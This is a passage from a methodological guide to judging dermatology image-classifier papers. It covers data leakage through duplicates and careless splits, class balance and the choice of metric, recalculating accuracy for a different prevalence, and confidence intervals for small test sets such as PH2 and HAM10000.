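It is also unclear how much the duplicates raised published scores. Cassidy and colleagues trained 19 networks on a balanced selection from their cleaned images, but did not train the same networks with the duplicates left in for comparison. The best network had an AUC of 0.80 on the ISIC 2020 test set, but none scored above 0.56 on the ISIC 2017 test set, which is close to guessing. The networks also started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet, which could explain part of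 the poor result.

### Small collections

Small collections such as PH2 are easier to check. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to rank pairs of images by similarity, then asked three experts to confirm the most likely duplicates. They counted a pair as duplicates only if all three experts agreed.

| Collection | Images | Near-duplicate pairs |
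|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE | 170 | 1 |
| PH2 | 200 | 0 |
| DDI (clinical photographs, Stanford) | 656 | 6 |
| Derm7pt (dermoscopic and clinical) | 2,022 | 9 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 | 56 |
| SD-128 (clinical photographs, 123 diagnoses) | 5,619 | 156 |

A random split of PH2 therefore does not leak through near-duplicates, although it can leak in the other ways described below. Gröger and colleagues also scored two existing classifiers before and after removing duplicates and irrelevant pictures. The largest change in AUC was a drop of 1.0 point, on DDI. Both classifiers had trained on other images, so the drop shows how far a few repeated or unsuitable test images can move a score by themselves, not the effect of leakage. The check does not need a doctor. On SD-128, three laypeople recognised near-duplicates about as well as the experts did.

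### Why the score rose after the leak was closed

DermaMNIST is a version of HAM10000 shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels so that researchers could test methods quickly. Its makers split it by image. Abhishek and colleagues got the file lists from them and found 1,006 lesions with images in more than one subset. The overlap between the training and test sets was 886 images from 641 lesions.

They then made two new versions. For DermaMNIST-C ("corrected"), they moved images from the validation and test sets into the training set until all the images of each lesion were in the same subset. For DermaMNIST-E ("extended"), they trained on all of HAM10000 and tested on the official ISIC 2018 test images, leaving out one image that the organisers had included as a joke. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network.

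| Version | Training images | Test images | Accuracy at 28 pixels | Accuracy at 224 pixels | AUC at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 0.920 |
| DermaMNIST-C | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% | 84.7% | 0.953 |
| DermaMNIST-E | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% | 68.5% | 0.896 |

Removing a leak should lower accuracy, but here it rose from 75.4% to 84.7%. Other things changed at the same time. The corrected training set is 17% larger, and the test set lost 778 images. Most of the remaining test images must show lesions photographed only once, because a lesion with several photographs could stay only if all of them were already in the test set. Lesions photographed once may be easier to diagnose, although the paper does not test this.

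The images had also changed. The original 224-pixel result used images enlarged from 28 pixels, which left them blurred, while Abhishek and colleagues reduced the full-size photographs directly. This cannot be the main reason accuracy rose, because accuracy at 28 pixels also went up by nine points.

Abhishek and colleagues therefore warn readers not to compare scores on DermaMNIST and DermaMNIST-C, since both the training and test images differ. They still suspect that leakage inflated the original scores, but their experiment cannot show by how much. The inflation can't be measured from the 68.5% on the official test images either. Those lesions are new to the network, but some also come from clinics that supplied no training images, which usually lowers accuracy.

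A better design trains one model on a leaky split and another on a clean split, then scores both on the same test images. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* describes such an experiment for photographs of the retina. It scores both models separately on patients whose other eye was in the training set and on new patients.

### Choosing the model on the test images

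Leakage can happen even when the training and test sets share no images. If a team saves its network at several points in training and keeps the version that does best on the test images, the reported score is the best of many attempts.

Suppose a team has 20 versions of a classifier, each of which would get 80% of all lesions right, and scores them on 200 images. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% by luck. Versions of one network make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but it still favours the team.

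Fitzpatrick17k, a well-known case, contains 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases, and most of the photographs are labeled by skin type. Abhishek and colleagues found that the original benchmark, by Groh and colleagues in 2021, had no separate test set, because its code used the same images to choose the best version of the network and to report the final accuracy.

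The collection also has many copies. Software found 1,425 pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as duplicates. Some photographs appear as many as ten times, and some copies have different diagnoses. Abhishek and colleagues removed the duplicates and the images that did not show skin, leaving 11,394 images, and published a fixed split into training, validation and test sets.

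They then repeated the original benchmark's seven experiments, and accuracy fell in three and rose in four. It fell from 26.7% to 4.7% on images that a dermatologist had checked, and rose from 20.2% to 24.1% on a random test set. They blame duplicates for the inflated original figures, but the cleaning also removed more than a third of the training images in the experiment where accuracy fell to 4.7%. As with DermaMNIST, the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

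### Copying images before the split

Teams often add altered copies of their training images, such as flipped or rotated versions, or repeat images of rare diagnoses to even out the classes. Neither is a problem if the team splits the data first and copies only the training images. If it copies first, versions of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets. If each image has two flipped copies and the team splits the data randomly 80/20, a test image has a 96% chance of having another version in training, the same as for a lesion with three photographs.

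Copying images of rare classes before splitting the data can put the same image in both the training and test sets. HAM10000 has 115 images of dermatofibromas and 6,705 of nevi. A team that copies the dermatofibroma images until the two classes are equal has about 58 copies of each, and a random split will then put copies of practically every one in both sets.

*CosSIF* (2023) kept altered copies of training images out of its HAM10000 test set, but it split the dataset with a standard function that shuffles individual images. Different photos of the same lesion could therefore end up in both the training and test sets.

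Adding altered copies of images to even out the classes may help little when the copies are kept out of the test set. Truong and colleagues added three altered copies of every training image that did not show a nevus, and accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 82.1% without the copies. Both networks already used random alterations during training, which did help, as accuracy was 77.5% without them. A paper that reports a large gain from evening out the classes should therefore state whether it made the copies before or after separating the test images.

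### A transfer test between two names for one collection

Researchers often train a classifier on one collection and test it on another to show that it works on unfamiliar images. The test only shows this if the two collections share no images. *Transformer-Based Foundation Learning for Robust and Data-Efficient Skin Disease Imaging* (Nasir, Alshaya and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 90.73% when training on ISIC 2018 and testing on HAM10000, and 91.45% in the other direction, and describes the target collection as "unseen".

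HAM10000 is the ISIC 2018 training set for diagnosis. Nasir and colleagues list about 7,100, 1,500 and 1,500 images for ISIC 2018 and about 7,000, 1,500 and 1,500 for HAM10000. Both totals are close to the 10,015 images in HAM10000, not the 11,720 in the official ISIC 2018 sets combined. They don't identify the ISIC 2018 images, so a reader cannot tell whether the two collections are the same. If they are, and the team split each one separately, about 70% of the images in each test set were in the other collection's training set. Splitting each collection by patient would not have prevented this overlap.

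The scores don't fit well with an overlap between training and test images. Networks usually get nearly all their training images right, so a test set in which 70% of the images came from training should give a very high accuracy. But the transfer scores are lower than the 94.87% and 97.32% that the same model reached within ISIC 2018 and HAM10000. The team may have used other images, or something else in the set-up may differ from the description. A list of image numbers would show whether the sets overlapped.

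The target collection was not fully "unseen". Before training on labelled images, the network learned from unlabelled training images pooled from all the collections, including the target. Even if that pool contained no test images, the network had already trained on images from the same source.

### Signs of leakage in a paper

Readers rarely have the file lists, but a paper often contains enough to raise a doubt:

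- The data section gives percentages for the split but mentions neither lesions nor patients. For HAM10000, it is safest to assume a split by image.
- The lesion counts add up to too many. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists 4,481, 1,494 and 1,495 lesions for its three subsets, which add up to exactly 7,470. The same sum for the original DermaMNIST is 8,516.
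- The test set has too many images of a rare diagnosis. A fifth of HAM10000 contains about 23 dermatofibromas, so a confusion matrix with several hundred must include copies.
- The total number of images equals the sum of several ISIC releases.
- The "external" test images come from the ISIC archive, and the team does not mention removing shared ones. The *CAMEO* team did this properly: it tested on 100 ISIC images of dark skin after excluding every HAM10000 image number.
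- The paper uses "validation" and "test" for the same images.
- The rarest diagnoses have the best scores.

*Skin-lesion segmentation using boundary-aware segmentation network and classification* (Amin, Azhar and colleagues, 2025) shows several of these signs. The team split each collection into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test images, and added flipped copies "to increase the number of images". The description of the data does not specify which step came first or mention grouping by lesion. On HAM10000, the classifier found every dermatofibroma and every vascular lesion, the two rarest diagnoses, but only 96% of the nevi. Vascular lesions look distinctive, but dermatofibromas are less so. In the lesion-level test by Truong and colleagues, by contrast, results were worse for rare diagnoses than for common ones, and balanced accuracy was 15 points below accuracy.

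The accuracy of 0.99 on MED-NODE also fails the whole-number check from the previous section. A fifth of MED-NODE is 34 images, and one error among 34 gives 0.97. The team may have swapped MED-NODE with PH2, because the results table lists PH2's three diagnoses instead of MED-NODE's two. But a fifth of PH2 is 40 images, and one error among 40 gives 0.975. A single error rounds to 0.99 only if the test set has at least 67 images. Adding two flipped copies of each image would bring the test set to 102 or 120 images, where one error does give 0.99. If the team made those copies before the split, 84% of the test images had another version in training.

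## Allow for class balance and the choice of measure

Accuracy gives the most weight to the most common diagnosis, so the accuracies in two papers may not be comparable if their class balances differ, even if both test sets are clean. Readers can often correct for this with arithmetic, which they can't do for most other differences between papers.

### Start with the majority baseline

The majority baseline is the accuracy a program gets by giving every image the most common label. It equals that label's share of the images, so it depends on both the collection and the classification question.

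| Test images | Question | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE | Melanoma or nevus | 58.8% |
| ISIC 2018 task 3, validation and test images | Seven diagnoses | 60.5% |
| HAM10000 | Seven diagnoses | 66.9% |
| PH2 | Melanoma or nevus | 80.0% |
| ISIC 2016, test images | Malignant or benign | 80.2% |
| HAM10000, only its melanomas and nevi | Melanoma or nevus | 85.8% |
| HAM10000 | Melanoma or anything else | 88.9% |
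| ISIC 2020, training images | Melanoma or not | 98.2% |

On HAM10000, the baseline (the accuracy from always giving the most common answer) depends on the task. An accuracy of 88% would be 21 points above the baseline for seven diagnoses, two points above it for melanoma versus nevus, and below it for melanoma versus anything else. The winner of the 2016 contest, with 85.5% accuracy, made 55 errors on 379 images, while always answering "benign" would have produced 75.

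Some networks give every image the most common diagnosis. In *Melanoma Recognition by Fusing Convolutional Blocks and Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, Pérez and Ventura (2021) trained a capsule network on eleven collections of melanomas and nevi. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. On three collections the MCC was 0.000 with all three training methods, probably because the network called every image a nevus. If so, its accuracy on those collections was 80%, 81% and 92%.

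Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app whose maker claims "99.8% accuracy". They point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported one could score about as high. If 2 people in 1,000 had a melanoma, such a program would score exactly 99.8%. The paper is about the EU's AI Act, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not name a measure.

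### One classifier, four accuracies

Suppose a test set has N images and the share of melanomas, the prevalence, is p. The classifier gets sensitivity × p × N melanomas right and specificity × (1 − p) × N other images right. Adding these and dividing by N gives:

accuracy = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p)

Accuracy is therefore an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the class shares. With equal shares, it equals balanced accuracy. If melanomas are rare, it is close to specificity, and sensitivity has little effect on it.

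Suppose classifier A has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% on every set. The table shows what a paper would report for it on four sets. "Alarms" are the cases it classifies as melanoma.

| Test set | Melanomas | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Alarms that are right | "No melanoma" answers that are right | F1-score | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 50% | 77.5% | 50.0% | 92% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
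| MED-NODE | 41.2% | 80.6% | 58.8% | 89% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| PH2 | 20% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 75% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ISIC 2020 | 1.76% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 18% | 99% | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Classifier A's accuracy rises by 17 points from the top row to the bottom, but it goes from well above the majority baseline to below it. On ISIC 2020 the classifier would find about 350 of the 584 melanomas and raise about 1,630 false alarms. A classifier is more accurate than always answering "no melanoma" only if more than half of the images it flags are melanomas. For classifier A, that happens when melanomas make up more than 7.7% of the images.

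The Associated Press headline *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) continues "in ruling out cancer". This wording suggests that 99.8% is the share of "no cancer" answers from the app, DERM by the British company Skin Analytics, that are right, not the share of all its answers. Like the figures in the column for "no melanoma" answers, that share also depends on prevalence. Classifier A misses 40% of melanomas, yet more than 99% of its "no melanoma" answers on ISIC 2020 are right. To judge the app, a reader needs its sensitivity and the share of cancers among the lesions it examined.

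Class balance can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Classifier B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. On the balanced set, B's accuracy is 85% and A's is 77.5%, but on PH2, A's is 88% and B's is 82%. Their accuracies are equal when a third of the images are melanomas.

### Move published results to the same class balance

To recalculate a two-class result for another prevalence, a reader needs its sensitivity and specificity. If a paper leaves one of them out, the reader may be able to calculate it from other reported numbers.

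| Figures in the paper | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Accuracy at any prevalence |
| Accuracy, sensitivity, class counts | Specificity = (accuracy − sensitivity × p) / (1 − p) |
| Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity | p = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity) |
| Accuracy, precision, recall | p = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision), and then specificity |
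| Recall for each of several diagnoses | Accuracy for any mix of those diagnoses |
| Accuracy and class counts only | A range |

The 2016 winner had a sensitivity of 50.7% and a specificity of 94.1%. Of the 379 lesions, 75 were malignant, a prevalence of 19.8% (third row of the table). Its accuracy would have been 72.4% with equal classes and 93.3% with the class balance of ISIC 2020.

The row for precision and recall is useful for the 19 networks tested on ISIC 2017 by Cassidy and colleagues, who did not report specificity. The most accurate network, VGG19, had an accuracy of 0.56, a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.41. The formula gives a prevalence of about 20% and a specificity of about 60%. The least accurate, InceptionV3, had an accuracy of 0.30, a recall of 0.94 and a calculated specificity of about 14%. If the classes were equal in size, the order would reverse, with an accuracy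 of 54% for InceptionV3 and about 50% for VGG19. Neither is a useful classifier, because their precision is about the same as the prevalence, so melanomas were no more common among the lesions they flagged than in the whole test set.

Two papers used images from ISIC 2018. *An analysis of data variation and bias in image-based dermatological datasets* (Filho, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.3% for its best network on seven diagnoses. *CNN Issues in Skin Lesion Classification* (Ramella and Serino, 2025) used only melanomas, nevi and benign keratoses. Its best network reached about 80% on a test set with the natural mix of classes, and the best network trained and tested on equal numbers of each class reached about 71%.

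Filho and colleagues report an "accuracy" for each diagnosis, by which they mean recall. It was 96% for nevi, 69% for benign keratoses and 59% for melanomas, an average of 74.7%. Ramella and Serino report each network's average recall, which equals the accuracy it would have if the classes were the same size.

| Network | Published accuracy | Three diagnoses in equal shares | Three diagnoses, 75% of them nevi |
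|---|---|---|---|
| Filho and colleagues, best network | 84.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| Ramella and Serino, natural mix | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Ramella and Serino, equal classes | 71% | 71% | Not possible |

The published figures for the first and last rows are 13 points apart, but on equal classes the gap is 4 points. The remaining gap could come from the networks or from other differences between the studies. Ramella and Serino had only 2,100 training images, and their network chose from three diagnoses instead of seven. They also split the images at random without saying whether they kept images of the same lesion together, so some of their test lesions may have appeared in training. The last cell is empty because the recall for nevi can't be calculated from an average recall.

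The choice of "ISIC 2018" test images also affects accuracy. Weighting the seven recalls by the class shares of HAM10000 gives an accuracy of about 86%, two points above the published 84.3%, probably because Filho and colleagues used the official test images. Ramella and Serino's class counts imply that only 60.5% of the validation and test images together are nevi, compared with 66.9% of HAM10000. A team that tested the same network on a random held-back fifth of HAM10000 would report an accuracy about two points higher.

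When a paper gives only accuracy and class counts, the reader can't recalculate the accuracy for a different class balance but can find its limits. An accuracy of 88% on PH2 is consistent with 40% sensitivity and perfect specificity, or with perfect sensitivity and 85% specificity. With equal classes, the accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 92.5%. The range is narrower for higher accuracies, such as 95% to 98.8% for an accuracy of 98% on PH2.

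A reported average recall can mislead because some software weights each class's recall by the size of the class, and the resulting average always equals accuracy. If a paper on an unbalanced set reports the same number for recall and accuracy, the recall adds no information.

Other teams calculate accuracy separately for each diagnosis, then average the results. For dermatofibroma, for example, an image counts as correct if the program rightly said that it was or was not a dermatofibroma. Each misdiagnosed image counts as an error for only two diagnoses, the true one and the one the program chose. With seven diagnoses, an ordinary accuracy of 80% therefore becomes 94.3%. Answering "nevus" for every image in HAM10000 scores 90.6%.

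### The assumption behind the recalculation

The recalculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the other set. This holds if the other set has a different proportion of melanomas but contains the same kinds of melanoma and benign lesion, photographed in the same way, and the team keeps the same threshold.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) varied only the class balance of the test images in 30 medical imaging tasks, none of them involving skin. Accuracy, F1-score and MCC shifted widely, while balanced accuracy and AUC did not, as their formulas predict.

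Ignoring prevalence can cause a far larger error than the formula does. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a study outside medicine, a detector's alarms were right 100% and 91% of the time on two sets where most cases were positive. On a third set, with 10.5% positives, they were right only 18.3% of the time, far below the 95.5% average of the first two. A calculation from the detector's error rates gave 17.7%, but it used the sensitivity measured on the third set itself. The close match therefore supports the arithmetic but is little evidence that sensitivity carries over from one set to another.

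For skin images, a classifier's accuracy within each class often changes from one test set to another. Codella and colleagues report that the ISIC 2018 winner had a balanced accuracy of 0.875 on test images from the institutions that supplied the training set and 0.925 on the 316 from other institutions. Class shares do not affect balanced accuracy, so the five-point difference must come from the images themselves or from chance in a small group. Correcting for class balance also doesn't remove differences in case difficulty, for example when one team's nevi all looked suspicious enough to remove and another's came from routine monitoring.

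### Balanced training images and balanced test images

Teams often balance their images when the classes are unequal in size. This changes the classifier if they balance the training images, and the measurement if they balance the test images. Many experiments do both, which makes their accuracies hard to interpret.

Ramella and Serino, for example, started from 10,380 images of melanomas, nevi and benign keratoses. They drew one set of 3,000 at random and another of 3,000 with 1,000 images of each diagnosis, and divided each set into 2,100 images for training, 600 for validation and 300 for testing. On each set, they trained twelve models based on four standard networks, five times each, both with and without weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the best value of each measure, so the values may come from different models.

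| Pretrained on ImageNet | Images for training and testing | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Natural mix | about 75% | 80% | 67% |
| Yes | Equal classes | 33% | 71% | 71% |
| No | Natural mix | about 75% | 79% | 65% |
| No | Equal classes | 33% | 70% | 70% |

With pretrained networks, balancing lowered accuracy by nine points, from 80% to 71%, but raised average recall, which removes the effect of the test set's class balance, from 67% to 71%. The 80% and 67% in the top row differ because of the measure, since both describe the same model on the same images. The rise from 67% to 71% may come from the change in training images, model or test images. It is also uncertain, because the natural test set had only about 38 melanomas.

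Ramella and Serino conclude that teams should balance their data whenever they can, but their design favours that conclusion. Both training sets had 2,100 images, but the balanced one had 700 melanomas and the other only about 260, although the full collection had 1,305. A real team would not leave out melanomas to preserve the natural mix, so it would have to choose between using all its images and discarding most of its nevi to balance the classes.

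Cassidy and colleagues balanced their training set. After cleaning, it had 3,924 melanomas and 41,666 other images, and they discarded non-melanoma images until the classes were equal, which left 7,848 images in total. They then tested on ISIC 2017, where about a fifth of the lesions are melanomas. InceptionV3 classified about 87% of the test images as melanomas. Poor learning explains much of this, since the AUC was only 0.53, but balanced training also pushes a network towards false alarms. Because half of its training images are melanomas, its scores are too high for a test set where only a fifth are.

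A team can correct the scores without retraining. If a network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions gives a lesion a score of 0.5, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 1. On a set with 20% melanomas, the team multiplies those odds by 0.2 / 0.8, which gives 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5 for the corrected probability, a lesion needs an original score of 0.8 to count as a melanoma. This works if the original scores were accurate probabilities, which the team should check on validation images.

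To separate the two effects, a team can train one network on the natural mix of diagnoses and another on a balanced set, then score both on the same test images and report the recall for each diagnosis. In the test described earlier, Truong and colleagues kept the test images fixed in this way and found no gain in accuracy from balancing the classes.

### The measure can decide the winner

Even when classifiers are tested on the same images, their ranking depends on the measure. The 2018 diagnosis contest ranked 141 submissions by balanced accuracy. Codella and colleagues list several measures for the five best entries. The last column is the average of the seven AUCs they give for each entry.

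| Place | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | AUC for melanoma | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.885** | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.946 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 0.948 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.856 | **0.896** | **0.959** | **0.987** |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.945 | 0.978 |

The fourth-placed entry has the best score of these five on every measure except balanced accuracy, which decided the ranking. Nevi make up about 60% of the test images but are only one of the seven classes, so they carry about 60% of the weight in accuracy and one seventh in balanced accuracy. If we treat the other six diagnoses as one group, we can estimate from the published figures that the winner recognised about 82% of nevi and 90% of the other lesions, while the fourth-placed entry recognised about 93% of nevi and 84% of the others.

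The fourth-placed entry's lead in AUC may mean that its scores were slightly better but its rule for turning them into diagnoses was less suitable. A rule that gave "nevus" as the diagnosis less often might have raised its ranking. Part of a gap in balanced accuracy can therefore come from a decision rule that a team could change in minutes.

The ranking by accuracy changes between parts of this test set. The fourth-placed entry was more accurate than the winner on images from the training institutions (0.907 against 0.841) but less accurate on images from elsewhere (0.854 against 0.886). The winner had the higher balanced accuracy on both groups.

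Accuracy and F1-score also ranked the models differently in Filho and colleagues' results. ResNet152 had a higher accuracy than DenseNet201 (81.1% against 75.3%) but a lower F1-score (59.1% against 66.5%).

### Choosing a measure

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, set out how to choose measures for medical images. A group of 73 experts settled the recommendations over several rounds of voting. Users first describe their problem, including the class shares in the test set and in the patients they care about, and then follow a decision tree. For diagnosing whole images it leads to several measures:

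- one figure for all classes together, which may be accuracy, balanced accuracy, MCC or expected cost
- usually a measure for each class, such as the F1-score, because an overall figure can hide a class on which the classifier fails
- always a measure that covers many thresholds, by default AUC
- if the scores will serve as probabilities, a measure of how accurate those probabilities are

Accuracy is a reasonable choice if the test set has the same class proportions as the patient population and all mistakes matter equally. Skin-lesion collections rarely meet either condition. Other measures also have weaknesses.

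**Balanced accuracy** is easy to compare across class balances, but it gives great weight to rare diagnoses. A random fifth of HAM10000 has about 23 dermatofibromas and 1,341 nevi, so one misdiagnosed dermatofibroma lowers balanced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and one misdiagnosed nevus by 0.01. A few images can therefore decide a ranking, and recall measured on so few is very uncertain. Balanced accuracy also gives recall on dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, the same weight as recall on melanoma.

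With two classes, balanced accuracy implicitly weights one kind of error against the other. One missed melanoma lowers it as much as four false alarms on PH2 and as much as 56 on ISIC 2020, only because ISIC 2020 has 56 other images for every melanoma.

**AUC** does not change with prevalence, which makes it attractive for comparing papers. But it includes performance at thresholds that no clinic would use, so Codella and colleagues preferred balanced accuracy. Suppose classifier C scores 60% of melanomas above every nevus and ranks the rest at random among the nevi. Classifier D scores every melanoma above 60% of the nevi and ranks the melanomas at random among the other 40%. Both have an AUC of 0.80, but to find 95% of melanomas, C would raise false alarms on 87.5% of nevi and D on 38%.

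A classifier with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when melanomas are rare. Filho and colleagues give the AUC of the winning entry for ISIC 2020 as 0.96. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have roughly that AUC, but on ISIC 2020 only 14% of the lesions it flagged would be melanomas.

**Sensitivity at a fixed specificity** compares classifiers at a threshold that a clinic might use, and it doesn't depend on prevalence. The ranking can change with the point chosen. At a specificity of 90%, C finds 64% of melanomas and D finds 25%, but D ranks ahead when both must find 95% of melanomas. Papers need to use the same point for their figures to be comparable, and few do. A team should set the threshold on validation images, not on the test images.

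**Macro F1**, the average of the F1-scores for each class, falls with false alarms as well as missed cases. It is useful for ranking classifiers on the same images, as in the MILK10k benchmark, but it is a poor choice for comparing papers because F1 is calculated partly from precision, which depends on prevalence. Classifier A's F1-score for melanoma fell from 0.73 on the balanced set to 0.27 on ISIC 2020, although its sensitivity and specificity did not change. MCC has the same problem when melanomas are very rare.

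**Expected cost** makes explicit how bad each kind of mistake is judged to be, and Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend it when some mistakes are worse than others. A team assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, multiplies it by how often that mistake would occur at the chosen prevalence, and adds up the results. If every mistake costs 1, expected cost is the error rate, or 1 minus accuracy.

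If a missed melanoma counts as ten false alarms, the average penalty per image at the prevalence of PH2 is 0.84 for classifier A and 0.36 for classifier B, so B is better, although A is six percentage points more accurate. At the prevalence of ISIC 2020, the penalties are 0.12 for A and 0.21 for B, so A is better. B would be better there only if a missed melanoma counted as at least 28 false alarms.

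The factor of ten or 28 cannot be measured. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that such a factor puts a patient's death and a health service's efficiency on one scale, which some ethicists reject. They recommend that developers report measures separately and explain the judgements behind them. Separate measures also help readers compare papers, because readers can use sensitivity, specificity and the class counts to calculate a two-class classifier's expected cost for any costs and any prevalence.

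## Work out how much a small test set can show

The recalculations in the last section don't account for uncertainty in the published sensitivity and specificity. If a team measured sensitivity on only eight melanomas, that figure is very uncertain. Some of this uncertainty carries over into any accuracy calculated from it, and more does when prevalence is higher. Readers can judge how uncertain the published figures are from the number of test images and the number of melanomas among them.

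### A confidence interval for one accuracy

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured figure, such as accuracy. If a hundred teams each tested the same classifier on a new test set drawn from the same population of lesions and calculated an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the classifier's true accuracy.

The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of test images. It works badly for small test sets and high accuracies, which often occur together in this field. For 39 correct answers out of 40 it gives 92.7% to 102.3%, and for 40 out of 40 it gives a range of zero width. A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids both problems:

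limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Suppose a team holds back 20% of PH2, which is 40 images, and its classifier gets 39 right (97.5%). Then z²/n is 0.096, and the limits are (1.023 ± 0.068) / 1.096, which gives 87.1% and 99.6%.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked how often such intervals contain the true value. They took the outputs of 19 classifiers on 12 medical imaging tasks, some with dermoscopic images, smoothed each classifier's outputs, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from the result. With ten test images, Wilson's intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results, did so 88% to 91% of the time. The difference became negligible at about 25 images.

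The winner of the 2018 contest had an accuracy of 85.1% on 1,512 images, for which Wilson's formula gives an interval of 83.2% to 86.8%. The gap between 85.1% and the 97.5% is 12.4 points, but combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly 2 to 15 points. That range accounts only for chance in which lesions ended up in each test set, not for the different clinics, diagnoses and reference standards.

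An interval is also calculated as if the test images were independent. André and colleagues warn that including several images from one patient will generally make it too narrow. HAM10000 has 10,015 images of 7,470 lesions, and if a classifier gave the same answer for all photographs of the same lesion, the correct interval would be about 30% wider.

*Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features* reports an accuracy of 96.1% on HAM10000, with a bootstrap interval of 95.2% to 96.9%. Wilson's formula gives the same interval for 2,003 test images, a fifth of the collection. The paper describes its lead over the best earlier method, at 95.8%, as consistent though modest. But 95.8% lies inside the interval, and the earlier figure has its own uncertainty. If both methods had 2,003 test images, the lead of 0.3 points would be about six images, and the true difference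 could be anything from 0.9 points in favour of the earlier method to 1.5 points in favour of the new one.

### Sensitivity depends on the number of melanomas

The 40 held-back images from PH2 include only 8 melanomas. If the classifier finds all 8, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is about 68%. (When a classifier misses none of n melanomas, the lower limit is n / (n + 3.84).) A classifier that finds only 68% of melanomas would find all 8 in about 4.6% of such tests (0.68⁸). The two early studies with 100% sensitivity in the 2008 review by Blum and colleagues had 18 and 63 melanomas, so their lower limits are 82% and 94%.

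To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 1.96² × s(1 − s) / 0.05² melanomas, where s is the sensitivity it expects. That is 246 melanomas for a sensitivity of 80% and 139 for 90%. Dividing by the prevalence of melanoma gives the total number of test images.

Prevalence varies widely between sources. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports 2,857 positives among 12,413 images from Barcelona, but only 34 among 4,365 in one set from Vienna.

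| Images with the same prevalence as | Melanomas | Test images needed, sensitivity near 80% | Test images needed, sensitivity near 90% | Melanomas in the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE | 41% | 600 | 340 | 70 |
| Barcelona images | 23% | 1,070 | 600 | 2,857 |
| PH2 | 20% | 1,230 | 700 | 40 |
| HAM10000 | 11% | 2,210 | 1,250 | 1,113 |
| ISIC 2020, training images | 1.8% | 14,000 | 7,900 | 584 |
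| Vienna set | 0.8% | 31,600 | 17,800 | 34 |

MED-NODE and PH2 have too few melanomas even if a team tests on every image. A classifier that found 32 of the 40 melanomas in PH2 would have a sensitivity of 80%, with an interval from 65% to 90%. A random fifth of HAM10000 has about 223 melanomas, which gives an interval of 5.3 points either way and just misses the target.

A team can measure sensitivity where melanoma is rare by adding melanomas to the test set instead of photographing 14,000 lesions. Sensitivity does not depend on prevalence, so this works as long as the added melanomas resemble the ones doctors see in that setting. The team should then report sensitivity and specificity separately, since accuracy on this mixture would not describe any real group of patients.

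Measures that average over diagnoses, such as balanced accuracy, have the same problem with every rare class. A fifth of HAM10000 contains about 23 dermatofibromas. If a classifier recognises 20 of them, its recall is 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 95%. In the experiments by André and colleagues, measuring balanced accuracy to within ±2.5 points typically took about 1,000 test images. Bootstrap intervals for accuracy came close to their nominal 95% coverage with about 50 images, but those for balanced accuracy needed three times as many.

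### Cross-validation on 200 images

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) advises against relying on a single held-back test set when a dataset is small. The usual alternative is cross-validation. With five folds, it gives test predictions for all 200 PH2 images instead of 40.

Those 200 answers come from five classifiers, each trained on 160 images, so they differ from a test of one classifier on 200 new images. Any two of the five share 120 training images. Each image tests one classifier and helps train the other four, so if a few unusual melanomas mislead the training, each affects four classifiers, and the errors in different rounds are related. The team would normally train its final classifier on all 200 images, and cross-validation never tests that one.

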